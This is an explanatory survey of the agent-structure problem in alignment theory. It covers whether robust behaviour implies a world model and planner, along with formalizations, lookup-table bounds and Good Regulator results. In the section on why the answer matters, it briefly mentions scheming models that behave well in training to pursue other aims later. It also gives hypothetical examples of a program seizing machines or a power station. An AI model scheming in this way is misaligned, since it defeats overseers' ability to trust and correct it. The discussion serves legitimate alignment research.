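# The agent-structure problem as an open problem for alignment theorists

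## What does the agent-structure problem ask, and what would count as an answer?

The agent-structure problem is the question of whether a system that reliably brings about a particular outcome, across many circumstances, must contain a model of the world and a process that plans with it. It belongs to agent foundations, the branch of AI alignment research that tries to define mathematically what an agent is. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, a page by a research group that works on the question, describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed the question in 2019. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gave it its best-known form in 2022, and Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, has since tried to formalize it. No one has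 proved or refuted the conjecture, and researchers have not agreed on a mathematical statement of it.

### Behaviour and structure

Suppose a robot has to carry parcels to one room of a large building in which people keep locking and unlocking doors. The robot keeps a map. When it meets a locked door, it marks the door on the map, looks for another route and takes the first step along it. Now suppose an engineer runs this planner through every sequence of observations it could meet and records the action it takes after each one in a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each input (here, everything the robot has observed so far) with an output. The table would be enormous, since with ten possible observations at each step it needs 10^20 rows for the twentieth step alone. A second robot that runs on the table would deliver parcels exactly as well as the first, even though the table contains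 no map and nothing in it looks for a route.

The two robots have the same agent-like behaviour. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes such behaviour as making the world go a certain way instead of the way it would have gone by default; the more specific the target, the more agentic the behaviour. An observer can judge this from outside, but agent-like structure is internal. Altair's working hypothesis gives it three parts. A world model holds information about the surroundings and updates as observations come in. A planning module finds candidate actions and uses the model to predict what each would do. A representation of values then determines which predicted outcome is best. To avoid prejudging whether something is an agent, Altair uses the word "policy" for anything that turns observations into actions, whatever its internal structure. The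 two robots' policies are behaviourally equivalent, meaning they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but only the first robot has agent-like structure.

Dovetail's page *Agent* gives an intuitive argument for expecting agent-like behaviour to come with agent-like structure. A sequence of actions that improves matters in one world will make them worse in some other world. A policy that succeeds in both must therefore use its observations to work out which world it is in, so it must have some kind of model. The last step is weak, because the lookup table also responds differently to different worlds, since each history of locked doors leads to a different row. Either the table contains a "model" in a very thin sense, in which case the conclusion is true but uninformative about the table's internal structure, or the argument needs a further premise that excludes tables.

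### Garrabrant's question

Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, but called the question badly specified because he did not know what either term should mean. He wanted definitions that would make the implication true, useful and faithful to the original idea. He mostly expected that no such definitions exist, but he thought looking for them was still worthwhile because it might show what the two terms ought to mean.

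The implication is trivially true if one defines agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. A version that avoids this circularity faces a different obstacle in Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure that reads a program's text and decides a non-trivial property of the function the program computes. Garrabrant was asking for a class of programs that one could identify equally well by what they do or by how someone wrote them, and he saw that this goes against the spirit of the theorem. He hoped to get around it by making the claim probabilistic and by taking a program's entire causal history into account.

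Garrabrant used causal history to deal with lookup tables. He argued that a giant table is not directly a counterexample, because the only way to obtain an agent-like table may be to search for it with an agent-like architecture. The parcel table is an example, since a planner filled in every row. A short program that prints every possible table is not a counterexample either, because somebody still has to point to the good one. Garrabrant's longer conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to anyone's attention. When a commenter raised the Sphex wasp, an insect that repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, Garrabrant replied that he wanted his notion of agent-like architecture to be general enough to include evolution. He added that evolution on its own might not get much beyond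 the wasp.

People design and train neural networks, so every trained network has agent-like structure somewhere in its causal history. The longer conjecture counts that structure, so it holds for every trained network and doesn't help us determine whether a particular one plans. Wentworth's version requires the structure to be inside the system.

### The 2022 version

Wentworth came to the question through what he calls selection theorems (*Selection Theorems*, 2021). These are results about what sort of agent a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour in a broad class of environments. They cover which components the agent has, what passes between them, and how they correspond to the underlying physical system. His leading example is coherence theorems. They show that any strategy no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximising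 expected utility under some probability distribution. The equivalence is only in behaviour, so if the parcel planner meets the condition, its table does too, and the theorems cannot distinguish them. Wentworth already listed Garrabrant's question among those that better theorems should answer.

In 2022 Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, wrote down the theorem Wentworth was after and put a bounty on it. Wentworth quotes and interprets Kwa's statement in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). As Wentworth interprets it, the theorem would show that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small portion of their possible states very likely has an internal world model and search process. The probability would approach 1 as model size, optimisation power, or "whatever" increases.

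"Far-away" here has the meaning given in *Optimization at a Distance* (Wentworth, 2022), which pictures the world as a graph of variables that influence one another. Two parts of the world are far apart when many layers of variables lie between them. The far-away condition rules out some trivial cases. Anyone can describe a rock as optimising its own movements by treating whatever it does as its goal, but a rock in the corner of a room has little effect on the rest of the room. A person planning a party, by contrast, influences an event many steps away.

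The commenter Thane Ruthenis found a gap in Kwa's wording. If little disturbs the target, a few simple rules will keep it where it should be, and no world model is necessary. Ruthenis proposed that the system must "robustly" steer, and gave the example of a thermostat that holds a room at its temperature while a hostile human civilisation tries to cool the room. Wentworth replied that he had always intended robustness but was so used to assuming it that he hadn't noticed it was missing, and he edited the post. In the comments on *Optimization at a Distance*, he also names robustness to changes in the environment as a necessary condition that the essay does not address. Much of what follows depends on the word "robustly", but neither Ruthenis nor Wentworth specified how wide a range of disturbances it covers.

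Wentworth defines search more exactly than world models, the other structure in the problem's conclusion. A search process takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or achieves the goal well. It need not list possible actions and evaluate each. Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) uses the example of a trip to the grocery store. A person with a full calendar first finds a free hour, then picks whichever shop is near, and never compares whole plans. The world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process, and the goal probably refers to things in the model. Wentworth does not specify what the queries look like.

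These parts count as structure because each is largely sealed off from the rest of the system by a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the information passing between two sides. Once you know the values in the blanket, inspecting one side tells you nothing more about the other. In the parcel robot, the route-finder takes in a destination and outputs a route. Given the destination and the route, the route-finder's inner workings carry no further information about the wheels. Wentworth allows for leaks that amount to noise, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in someone's brain.

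The route-finder also has a property that Wentworth calls retargetability. Given a different room, it returns a different route. The table has no input for the destination, so someone would have to rewrite every row to change the room. An engineer could add the destination to each row's input, which would multiply the table's length by the number of rooms, and the two robots would again behave the same. But the planner would still use one component for every destination, while the table would store each answer separately.

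Wentworth expects selection to produce the planner because, he argues, training tends to find compact policies. A policy that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it occupies a larger share of the space that training explores. When the tasks are varied, a few general parts take less room than many special ones. Ivan Vendrov objected in the comments that training with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, favours small parameter values, which is different from favouring short descriptions. Vendrov added that if the argument were right, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten or more, but in practice they managed about two before performance dropped badly. Lucius Bushnaq answered that the two kinds of simplicity may turn out to be nearly equivalent, citing mathematics that was then unfinished. The compression argument is far from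 a theorem, though it is a reason to look for one.

The definition of search may also pick out the wrong thing. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that it seems to include matrix inversion, a fixed procedure that returns the best answer to any of a large family of fitting problems. *Searching for Search* (2022) concludes that researchers do not really know what "search" is beyond the familiar algorithms.

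### Tests for a solution

Wentworth wrote his clarification partly because he expected people to solve the wrong problem. His criteria for an answer exclude behavioural equivalence, which rules out the coherence theorems and the Good Regulator theorem, an older result about control that people often cite as showing that a good controller must model what it controls.

A solution must also use a framework that could plausibly describe the everyday world. Wentworth rejects any framework in which the policy can observe the complete state of its environment, because real environments have hidden parts. He rejects state machines with too few states, and he requires a framework that can in principle handle a neural network or a living organism without becoming exponentially unwieldy. The framework may ignore quantum mechanics.

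A disproof has to meet a higher standard than a proof, because a proof can use any one framework that plausibly applies to the real world, while a disproof has to rule out all of them. Wentworth expects someone to model systems and environments as arbitrary programs and claim that Rice's theorem settles the question. This would not convince him, since real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. A disproof must still hold when the environment has the regularities of actual physics, such as a limit on how fast information can travel. His model for such a general disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gödel proved for one system of arithmetic with an argument that carries over to any other system that is expressive enough.

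This asymmetry is reasonable for a claim that does not yet have a fixed statement, but it makes the claim hard to refute. Wentworth told one commenter that a counterexample might well show him that the description was missing something, and told Ruthenis that a proposed solution may add conditions, as long as they are not judged too restrictive. Every counterexample can then become a new condition. As Garrabrant saw at the start, the risk is that theorists tighten the definitions until the implication holds by construction.

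### Flint's construction

Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, challenged the separation of world model from planner in the comments on Wentworth's post. Flint starts with an agent that has both parts and supposes that each works by some form of gradient descent, a method of improving something by many small steps in whichever direction helps most. Flint then describes a second agent that achieves the same control without ever forming a separate world model. It starts with an initial plan, then repeatedly samples a number of possible world models, scores each by how well it meets the modelling objective, and adjusts the plan slightly to do better in each sampled model, with more weight on the models that scored well.

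In symbols, let p be the plan, U(p, m) the plan's success in model m, w(m) the weight that m earns from its score, and η a small step size. One round of the loop is

p ← p + η · Σ w(mᵢ) ∇ₚU(p, mᵢ)

where the sum runs over the sampled models. On average this step points in the same direction as the gradient of the plan's expected success, with the expectation taken over models in proportion to how often the loop samples them times their weight. The usual convergence results for gradient descent then suggest that the loop ends up where an agent would that first computed the whole distribution over models and afterwards planned with it. Yet the loop stores no best model and no distribution. Someone who searched the computer's memory for the agent's overall beliefs about the world would not find them.

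Flint concedes that the second agent generally needs more computation. It draws new models at every step and discards them, whereas an agent that stores its best model has to find it only once. If one model in a million fits the observations, almost all of the draws are wasted. Flint said it would be very interesting to show that the most computationally efficient version has to separate modelling from planning, and that question remains open.

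Flint restated the argument in 2025 with a stronger conclusion, that the best agents cannot all be neatly separated because for every separated agent there is an equally good one that is not. The two are equally good only if we judge them by the plan each reaches given unlimited time and ignore how much computation each uses. Flint also applied the argument to any separated agent, though the construction covers only those that model and plan by gradient descent.

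The loop may have Wentworth's structure, although Flint suggests it doesn't. The commenter Q Home asked whether finding the good models is still a separate modelling job, and the point has some merit. One part of the loop produces models and weights, another uses them to improve the plan, and nothing else passes between the two. This interface looks much like a Markov blanket around a subsystem that generates beliefs but does not keep them. Flint suspected that the parts could be entangled further but did not show how. A single tangled agent built by hand would not refute the conjecture, which is about what is very likely among systems that some process has selected. Refuting it with tangled agents would require showing that selection often produces them despite their disadvantages.

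Dovetail's definition would in any case accommodate the loop. *Agent* allows a world model to be "mixed up with its planning strategy" and treats agent structure as a matter of degree, measured by distance from an ideal agent. The same program may therefore count against Wentworth's version of the problem and in favour of Dovetail's.

### Physical counterexamples

Other commenters looked for things that steer the world without planning. A user called Shmi suggested a black hole, which draws matter into a small set of states and contains nothing that resembles a search process. When Wentworth asked Flint for examples, Flint listed four but cautioned that they did not really rule the conjecture out. A nuclear bomb reliably changes everything around it. A pathogen released in a large population steers people towards coughing. Someone programs a computer to wait a day and then attack other machines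 through a Linux kernel flaw that nobody else knows about, and the computer takes over much of the internet. Natural selection spreads a species across a landscape, which the species then alters.

Requiring robustness rules out the attacking computer. As Adam Jermyn replied, the attack works only until someone patches the flaw, while a system that could model and plan would look for another one. Jermyn answered the pathogen example in the same way, since immune systems adapt and people develop vaccines; a pathogen that evolves in response becomes a case of natural selection. Eigil Rischel argued instead that hardly any of a computer's possible initial states contain such an attack, so an explanation of how it got there has to include the programmer, who certainly has a world model. Flint answered that hardly any arrangements of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen contain a programmer either,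 and that a single software attack is much simpler than a human being. Flint's argument seems stronger. Rischel's reply reintroduces Garrabrant's causal history, and with it the problem of where the history should stop.

The bomb is harder to exclude by requiring robustness, because hardly anything can resist it. Flint and Rischel both noted that it leaves its surroundings in a high-entropy condition, meaning a large part of their state space, so it may fail the premise for a reason other than robustness. Jermyn proposed the more general remedy of requiring that the system's actions depend on the situation it starts from, which excludes a bomb because it does the same thing everywhere. Nobody in the discussion applied this requirement to the black hole, but it works there too. Some such requirement is necessary, because a black hole is about as robust as a physical object can be.

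None of this rules out natural selection, which keeps adapting when circumstances change. Jermyn found it the most confusing of the four examples. DNA carries information about the world and selection resembles very short-sighted planning, but both descriptions need so many caveats that the concepts may be the wrong ones. Flint agreed and offered a clearer example, in which a computer sends out simple robots each day, keeps the designs that gathered the most of some resource, and sends out more like them. It is hard to say where the world model is in this system. If the computer also learns, from video of the previous day, to predict how a design will perform, and searches for designs with good predictions, then the system has a world model and a planner, both added to make the process faster. This fits Flint's earlier remark about efficiency, since a system may need explicit models to steer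 quickly but may be able to steer slowly without them.

The lookup table passes Jermyn's test because its actions depend on the situation in as much detail as the planner's do. To exclude it, we would have to limit its size or require success in new environments. Altair tries to do both in a formal setting.

### Why the answer matters

If some usable form of the conjecture is true, a system's observed behaviour puts a lower limit on how much agent-like structure it contains. Dovetail points out that developers already train models to a given level of measured performance, which such a theorem could take as its premise. Altair sees a second use in arguments about whether training is likely to produce a scheming model, one that behaves well only to pursue some other aim later. Those arguments often rest on informal estimates of how many models of each kind would do well in training, and Altair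 hopes to replace the estimates with proper counting. Dovetail's page *Defining agents* adds that a method for detecting an agent would probably also show where its world model and values are, and someone who knew that could try to give its search process a different goal.

Altair would find a disproof "equally exciting", and Dovetail gives a practical reason. If the conjecture is false, systems can perform well across a wide range of environments without being agents in structure, which Dovetail says "means they are less dangerous". Developers could then build capable, safe systems while sacrificing less performance or money.

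That step assumes, as Dovetail states openly in *Agent*, that the properties in its definition of an agent are a major source of the danger from AI. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* treats this as a claim that needs an argument, and separates the claim that advanced AI will be agentic from the claim that agentic systems will seek power. *Agent* also raises a difficulty for the assumption, because it describes what makes agents dangerous as a kind of behaviour, namely strongly optimising the state of the world across a wide variety of environments. A policy with that behaviour but without the structure would still have the feature that caused the worry. For example, a lookup table copied from a planner that would seize a power station would seize it too, and Flint's pathogen can kill a great many people without a plan.

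The table has no competence beyond its rows. A planner can map a building no one foresaw and carry on, and an intruder who got hold of the planner could give it a new goal. The table cannot map a new building or be redirected in this way, so it is probably less dangerous in circumstances outside those that produced it. But its makers cannot find its goal and correct it either. In an unfamiliar building, the second robot might stop at the first door that matches no row, or it might find a row that happens to match and drive the parcel down the stairs. Dovetail's claim would need support from a result about how policies without agent-like structure fail in unfamiliar circumstances.

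## How can the question be put into mathematics, and when can a lookup table be ruled out?

### Altair's set-up

Altair builds *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* on a set-up that is standard in reinforcement learning and control theory. An environment and a policy take turns. The environment, in some state s, emits an observation obs(s). The policy uses it to update its memory from m to m′ and takes the action act(m′), which moves the environment to a new state s′. If Φ_π and Φ_env are the two update rules, one round is

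m′ = Φ_π(m, obs(s)), then s′ = Φ_env(s, act(m′))

For simplicity, Altair makes each observation and each action a single bit. The policy never sees s itself, so the set-up allows for the hidden parts that Wentworth insists on. The set-up also places the policy outside the environment, although a real robot is part of the building it moves through and can get a wheel stuck in a door. Altair leaves this out because theories of agents embedded in their environments are much harder to work with.

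The next object is the environment class, written ENV. Every policy runs in every environment in the class, and all the environments share one set of possible states so that results are comparable. A function perf(π, t) gives a number for how well policy π has done by time t across the class. The natural choice is expected utility, which requires a value for each state and a probability for each environment. The environments in an infinite list cannot all have the same probability, so Altair suggests giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Scoring policies this way does not assume that the policies themselves maximise utility. A policy can also score well on one utility function while pursuing a different but similar one.

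The class of environments has to be varied, or policies with very little internal structure will do well. Altair's example is a class of mazes without loops, in which a policy succeeds if it ever reaches the end. A policy that keeps its left hand on the wall always succeeds, because it walks into each dead end and out again until it finds the end. It needs no map, since "left if possible, otherwise straight, otherwise right, otherwise back" covers every junction. This policy can fail once there are loops. If the end is inside a free-standing block with a corridor all the way round it, a policy that starts with its hand on the outer wall will walk past the entrance forever. Adding loops may not be enough, though. In a 2024 talk, *What structure is and why it matters*, Altair said that an algorithm that succeeded in all mazes would be impressive but not necessarily an agent.

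### The theorem Altair hopes for

Varied environments do not rule out lookup tables, since for any policy that performs well for a limited time, there is a table that performs equally well. Altair proposes capping the policy's description length, which is the length of the program that specifies it. A full table grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it soon exceeds any fixed cap. If a shorter program can reproduce the table's behaviour, that program may fit under the cap, and the relevant structure is then the program's.

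This leaves the policies that perform well enough and have short enough programs, but badly chosen cut-offs can leave none. If the cap on program length is too low, no program under it performs well. Altair therefore requires the cap to be at least as long as the description of an agent, which is still to be defined, so that at least one good policy always fits. Setting the required performance too high can also rule out every policy. With two possible actions per step, there are only 2^t action sequences in t steps, so there is a best possible performance that no policy can exceed. Altair avoids this problem by measuring the shortfall δ from ideal performance instead, because requiring δ to be close to zero is strict but possible to meet.

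The last object is a function struct(π), the degree of agent structure, which runs from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. The hoped-for result is a formula ε(t, δ, L) such that every policy that has run for t steps, falls short of ideal performance by at most δ and has a description of at most L bits satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, L)

Someone who knew how large a machine-learning model was, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the minimum agent structure it could have. If ε were 0.1, the model's agent structure would be at least 0.9. The inequality is trivially true if ε is always 1, so the theorem is interesting only if ε falls towards 0 as the running time grows and the shortfall shrinks. (Altair's formula has δ going to infinity, which must be a slip, since δ is a shortfall.) In the loop-free mazes, ε has to stay near 1, because the wall follower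 has a short program and, given enough time, no shortfall, yet it has hardly any agent structure.

Altair says this is not yet a conjecture, because it gives the type of each object but leaves most of them undefined. Nobody has specified the environment class or the performance measure. The policy class must represent both the structure and the behaviour of policies, and it must include tables, utility maximisers and whatever trained networks turn out to be. The largest gap is struct. Altair replied to a question about it in the comments that the post does not yet address how to measure it.

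One suggestion, from the 2024 talk, is to measure how many bits one algorithm is away from another using algorithmic information theory, which measures objects by the length of the programs that produce them. The parcel table is again a counterexample to the obvious version of this. A short program can turn the planner into its table, so the two are very close by that measure, although struct is supposed to put them at opposite ends of the scale. A usable distance would have to depend on something else, such as how a program computes its output.

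Even with a good definition, the bound would only be a minimum. When a commenter asked about agents hidden inside a policy, Altair answered that performance would not reveal an agent that didn't affect it during the measured time, although the bound should detect the agent in the limit. A test could therefore miss a planner that stays dormant throughout.

Altair also lists other forms a theorem could take. Perhaps any policy that does better than average has some agent structure, or perhaps only the perfect policy must be an agent. Agent structure might even turn out to be formally undecidable. Another option is to let the environment class grow instead of capping the program's length, so that any finite table eventually lacks rows for some inputs. Researchers have since proved small results using both approaches.

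### Excluding a table by its length

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood calculated how long a program must be if it is only a lookup table. Suppose someone tests a black box on n inputs and it gives the correct output each time. If it contains a table, the table has n rows and 2n cells, one for each input and output. The program can store a short codeword in each cell instead of the full string, and translate back when it finds the right row. Harwood still calls this a table because one can point to the row for any given input.

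The codewords cannot all be very short. The program has to read them from one long string of bits without separators, and any code that allows this obeys the Kraft–McMillan inequality,

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1

where lᵢ is the length of the i-th codeword in bits. A one-bit codeword uses up half of the available total and a two-bit codeword a quarter. If the i-th string fills nᵢ of the 2n cells, the table takes up Σ nᵢlᵢ bits. Minimising this subject to the inequality gives lᵢ = log₂(2n/nᵢ), so the commonest strings get the shortest codewords, and the smallest possible table has

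Σ nᵢ log₂(2n/nᵢ) bits

When all the inputs and outputs are different from one another, every nᵢ is 1 and the sum comes to 2n log₂(2n).

The smallest table for 501 inputs with distinct outputs needs about 9,989 bits, which would just fit in a program of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of text. The smallest table for 502 needs about 10,011 bits, so a 10,000-bit program that answers 502 such inputs correctly cannot be just a table. In Harwood's own example, a program of a million bits appends a thousand zeros to whatever it receives, and about 31,500 correct answers are enough to rule out a table. Real tables would be longer than these minimums, since the bound leaves out the code that translates and searches.

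Robots usually repeat a few actions, which makes their lookup tables smaller. Harwood notes that functions with few distinct outputs are easier to store and advises testers to choose inputs whose outputs should vary. If the parcel robot has four actions and uses each equally often, the formula gives n log₂(2n) + 3n bits, and it takes 740 correct actions instead of 502 to exclude a 10,000-bit table. The bound also assumes that the table stores its inputs. If the inputs have a standard order, a row's position can identify its input, so each row needs only two bits to store the action. About 5,000 rows would then fit in the same program. The exact threshold therefore depends on what counts as a table, although there is still a limit for any fixed program length.

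One commenter objected that calculating a function is, for most practical purposes, only a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood agreed that two programs with the same output for every conceivable input have no interesting difference. But a finite table covers only finitely many inputs. Human brains do not store a response to every possible sensory input, and a language model can receive far more sentences than it has room to list. In such cases, the table and the function must differ on some input, even if no one has tried it. Knowing which one a system uses helps predict its output there, and Harwood takes this to be the motivation for the whole agent-structure problem. The commenter replied that which algorithm a program uses usually matters more than whether it uses a table, and that nearly all real programs mix calculation and lookup. Harwood accepted both points.

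Programs that combine a lookup table with other calculation are a harder case. Another commenter described a program that divides its input by the table's length and looks up the remainder, so every input has a row. Harwood thinks such a program captures something about the function if its answers are right. For instance, a program that squares the last digit of a whole number can calculate the digit and read its square from a ten-row table, and Harwood counts this as computing the function. A rule that excluded tables from every part of a program would have to depend on the number of distinct outputs, and a robot with four actions has only four. Its program could sort every history into one of four groups and read the action from a four-row table, and all the interesting computation would then be in the sorting.

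The idea that a short program must contain mental machinery is older than the agent-structure problem. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a table that holds every possible conversation up to some length, with the right reply at each point. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle use it to pass for a person, but it grows exponentially with the length of the conversation and would not fit in the observable universe. Aaronson recounts how critics used the table's size against John Searle, who had argued that a program could converse perfectly and understand nothing. The critics replied that a giant table may understand nothing, but a compact program that gives the same replies would need representations of abstract concepts and a capacity for reasoning, because nothing else would explain its compactness.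 Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. Harwood's bound supports only the conclusion that a short program is not a pure table. The agent-structure problem needs the further step to mental machinery, and the wall follower shows that this step can fail when the task is easy.

### Excluding a table by its growth

Harwood compares one program with one set of tests, whereas Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers what happens as the number of tests grows without limit. On Choi's definition, a system memorises if its description gets longer as it produces more independent outputs, and it knows a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of outputs grows without bound. A circuit for adding n-digit numbers needs about twice as many gates when n doubles, so it does not know addition in this sense, even though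 it is far smaller than a table. A single program that adds numbers of any length does know addition, but it has no goal and makes no plans. Choi's criterion therefore separates algorithms from stored answers but does not identify which algorithms are agents.

Winter Cross, a fellow in Dovetail's research programme, applied a test of growth to policies in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026). Cross adapts a framework from Richens and colleagues in which a policy sees the full history of the environment's states as well as its goal, so nothing is hidden in the way Wentworth requires. The environments form a sequence E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. Each is finite and contains everything in the one before. A starting condition c consists of an initial state and a goal, and C_k is the finite set of starting conditions in E_k. Performance is the sum of the policy's chances of success,

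P_k(π) = Σ Pr(π succeeds from c), summed over all c in C_k

High performance in any one environment is no evidence of structure, because a large enough lookup table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance. Cross therefore defines robustness as the rate at which P_k grows with k.

Suppose E_k consists of k buildings, and building j is a corridor with j rooms along its left side. The robot starts beside the first door with a parcel for one of the rooms, and the delivery counts as correct if the first room it enters is the right one. A robot that always turns left makes one correct delivery in each building, so k in total, and one that always goes forward makes none. A robot that gets every delivery right makes 1 + 2 + … + k, or k(k + 1)/2. For a thousand buildings, the totals are 1,000, 0 and 500,500.

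Now suppose a robot has a table with the right actions for the first 50 buildings and turns left whenever it finds no matching row. It makes all 1,275 deliveries in those buildings and one in each building after that, for a total of 2,225 in a thousand buildings. A larger table would run out of rows later, but from then on the robot would still make only one delivery per building.

Cross's proof makes the same argument in general. A lookup-table policy has finitely many rows and a default action d for everything else. Every input includes the starting condition, so the rows mention only a finite set of starting conditions, C_T. From any other start the policy never finds a row, however long it runs, and it behaves exactly like the policy that always takes d. Since it can succeed at most once for each starting condition in C_T,

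P_k(table) ≤ |C_T| + P_k(always d)

The first term does not change as k grows. So if a policy's performance grows without limit, and faster than the performance of any constant action, the policy is not a lookup table.

"Faster" is a demanding condition because growth rates ignore constant factors. If always turning left succeeded in one delivery out of ten, however large the environments became, a perfect robot would do only ten times as well. The two would then count as equally robust. The theorem therefore applies only where each constant action's share of successes falls towards zero, at least along some sequence of ever larger environments.

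To show what structure a policy must have if it is not a lookup table, Cross assumes that the policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, changes state according to each symbol, and outputs the action attached to the state it ends in. There are infinitely many inputs but finitely many actions, so the policy must output at least one action for infinitely many inputs. If there were only one such action, the remaining inputs would be finitely many exceptions, and the policy would be a lookup table. A policy that is not a lookup table must therefore have at least two actions that it outputs for infinitely many inputs each.

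Infinitely many inputs must include some longer than the machine's number of states. While reading one of these, the machine has to enter some state twice, and so goes round a loop. So there is a loop that leads to the first action and a loop that leads to the second. A table's automaton has loops too, but all of them lead to the default action.

Cross concludes that the two loops must be distinct because they end in states with different actions. But they can still be the same circuit. For example, a machine that switches between two states at every symbol, with the action "left" in one and "right" in the other, has a single circuit that passes through both. The argument still shows that at least two different actions can each follow a loop, and Cross reads this as a sign that the policy uses some pattern its inputs share.

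The pattern may be very simple. In the corridor example, let the last symbol of the input be 1 if the door beside the robot matches the parcel's label and 0 if it doesn't. A two-state machine can go to "turn left" whenever it reads a 1 and to "go forward" whenever it reads a 0. Each state has a loop back to itself, and the machine ignores everything except the last symbol. It makes all 500,500 deliveries, so it outgrows every constant action and has the structure that the theorem guarantees, but it has no map and never compares two plans. The encoding can do the matching for the robot because Cross requires only that different inputs become different strings.

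Assuming a finite automaton also excludes some policies that we would want to call agents. A machine with a fixed number of states cannot hold a complete map of buildings that grow without limit, so the theorem does not cover a planner that keeps such a map. Cross reports a similar result for pushdown automata, which add an unlimited stack of memory that the machine can read only from the top, and proposes deterministic Turing machines as a next step. The result also holds if the environment stays fixed while the number of goals grows.

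Cross says the loops are far from what we would need to call a policy an agent. Cross's other proposal is to assume more about the environments, in the hope that robust success in them would require something like a world model or a search process. In the corridors, the assumptions would at least have to exclude any case in which the last symbol is enough to choose the correct turn, for example by making that turn depend on a locked door the robot passed much earlier.

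## Does performing well require a model of the world?

Once we have ruled out a lookup table, we still need to work out what a successful policy contains. Several theorems concern one candidate, a world model. Wentworth wanted the model to be a separate subsystem that the planner can consult. Most of these theorems use "model" in a weaker sense, and how much we can infer from each one about the inside of a policy depends on how it defines the term.

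### The Good Regulator theorem and its repair

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator whose action, together with the state of a system, fixes an outcome. At an airport, for instance, the control tower is the regulator and the positions of the aircraft are part of the system's state. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures in bits how spread out a probability distribution is:

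H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z))

It is 0 if the outcome never varies and 5 if 32 outcomes are equally likely.

An optimal regulator never takes two actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state of the system. If it did, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. When two actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them, so the simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because its action is a function of the system's state.

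This is a very weak sense of "model". A regulator that takes the same action in every state qualifies if that action is optimal. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so one that copies the state to its output would also count. Even after a small correction, the theorem shows only that a simple optimal regulator behaves identically to one that works out the system's state and then acts on it. Conant and Ashby themselves remark that one might seem able to make almost any claim true "simply by adjusting the definitions", a danger Garrabrant later saw in the agent-structure problem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, treat the model as an observer's interpretation of an agent that performs a regulation task. This view fits the many artificial-life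 systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside them.

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a limited memory. The regulator first receives some information X about the system's state S and stores a summary M of X. Later it receives information Y, which determines what problem it faces, and it must act using only M and Y.

Suppose the parcel robot patrols the building in the morning and learns its delivery in the afternoon. Trying a door that turns out to be locked wastes ten minutes, and a detour takes d minutes. If the door is locked with probability q, the robot should try it when 10q is less than d. If d were the same for every delivery, the robot would need to remember only one bit, "try it" or "go round". But if d can be anything from 0 to 10, a robot that believes q is 0.6 and one that believes it is 0.7 must act differently when d is 6.5, so their memories must differ.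 If the robot also stores as little as it can, it will keep nothing else about the morning, and M will correspond one-to-one to q.

In general, M must correspond one-to-one to the probability distribution over S given X. Wentworth's result requires four conditions: the regulator decides optimally, its information arrives in at least two stages, it stores as little as possible, and the later problems are varied enough that any two different beliefs call for different actions in at least one of them.

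Unlike the original theorem, the repaired one applies to the inside of the regulator. But it assumes that the regulator has a memory with a clear boundary, and it does not specify how the regulator uses what it remembers. A robot could satisfy the theorem without planning anything by following two lists, one that pairs each possible morning with a value of M, and another that pairs each combination of a value of M and a delivery with an action.

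### Information about the current state

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved an inequality that does not require the policy to be optimal. They stated it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999) and developed it in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). Let X be the state of the environment before a single action A, and Y the state afterwards. The policy's achievement is the fall in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(Y), and the inequality is

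ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

The last term is the mutual information between state and action, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces one's uncertainty about the state. A blind policy chooses its action independently of the state, so its mutual information is zero. ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. A policy that achieves a larger reduction must have information about the state. In the theorem, this information serves as a minimal stand-in for a model.

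A guessing game illustrates the terms. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants to reduce the output's entropy as far as possible from its starting value of 5 bits. A blind player can do no better than always guess the same string, say 11111. The output is then 00000 two times in 32, and the entropy is 4.94 bits. A player who sees the first bit and guesses 1 for the rest turns two strings into 00000 instead of one, which lowers the entropy to 4.85 bits. Seeing two bits lowers it to 4.64, and seeing all five lowers it to 0.

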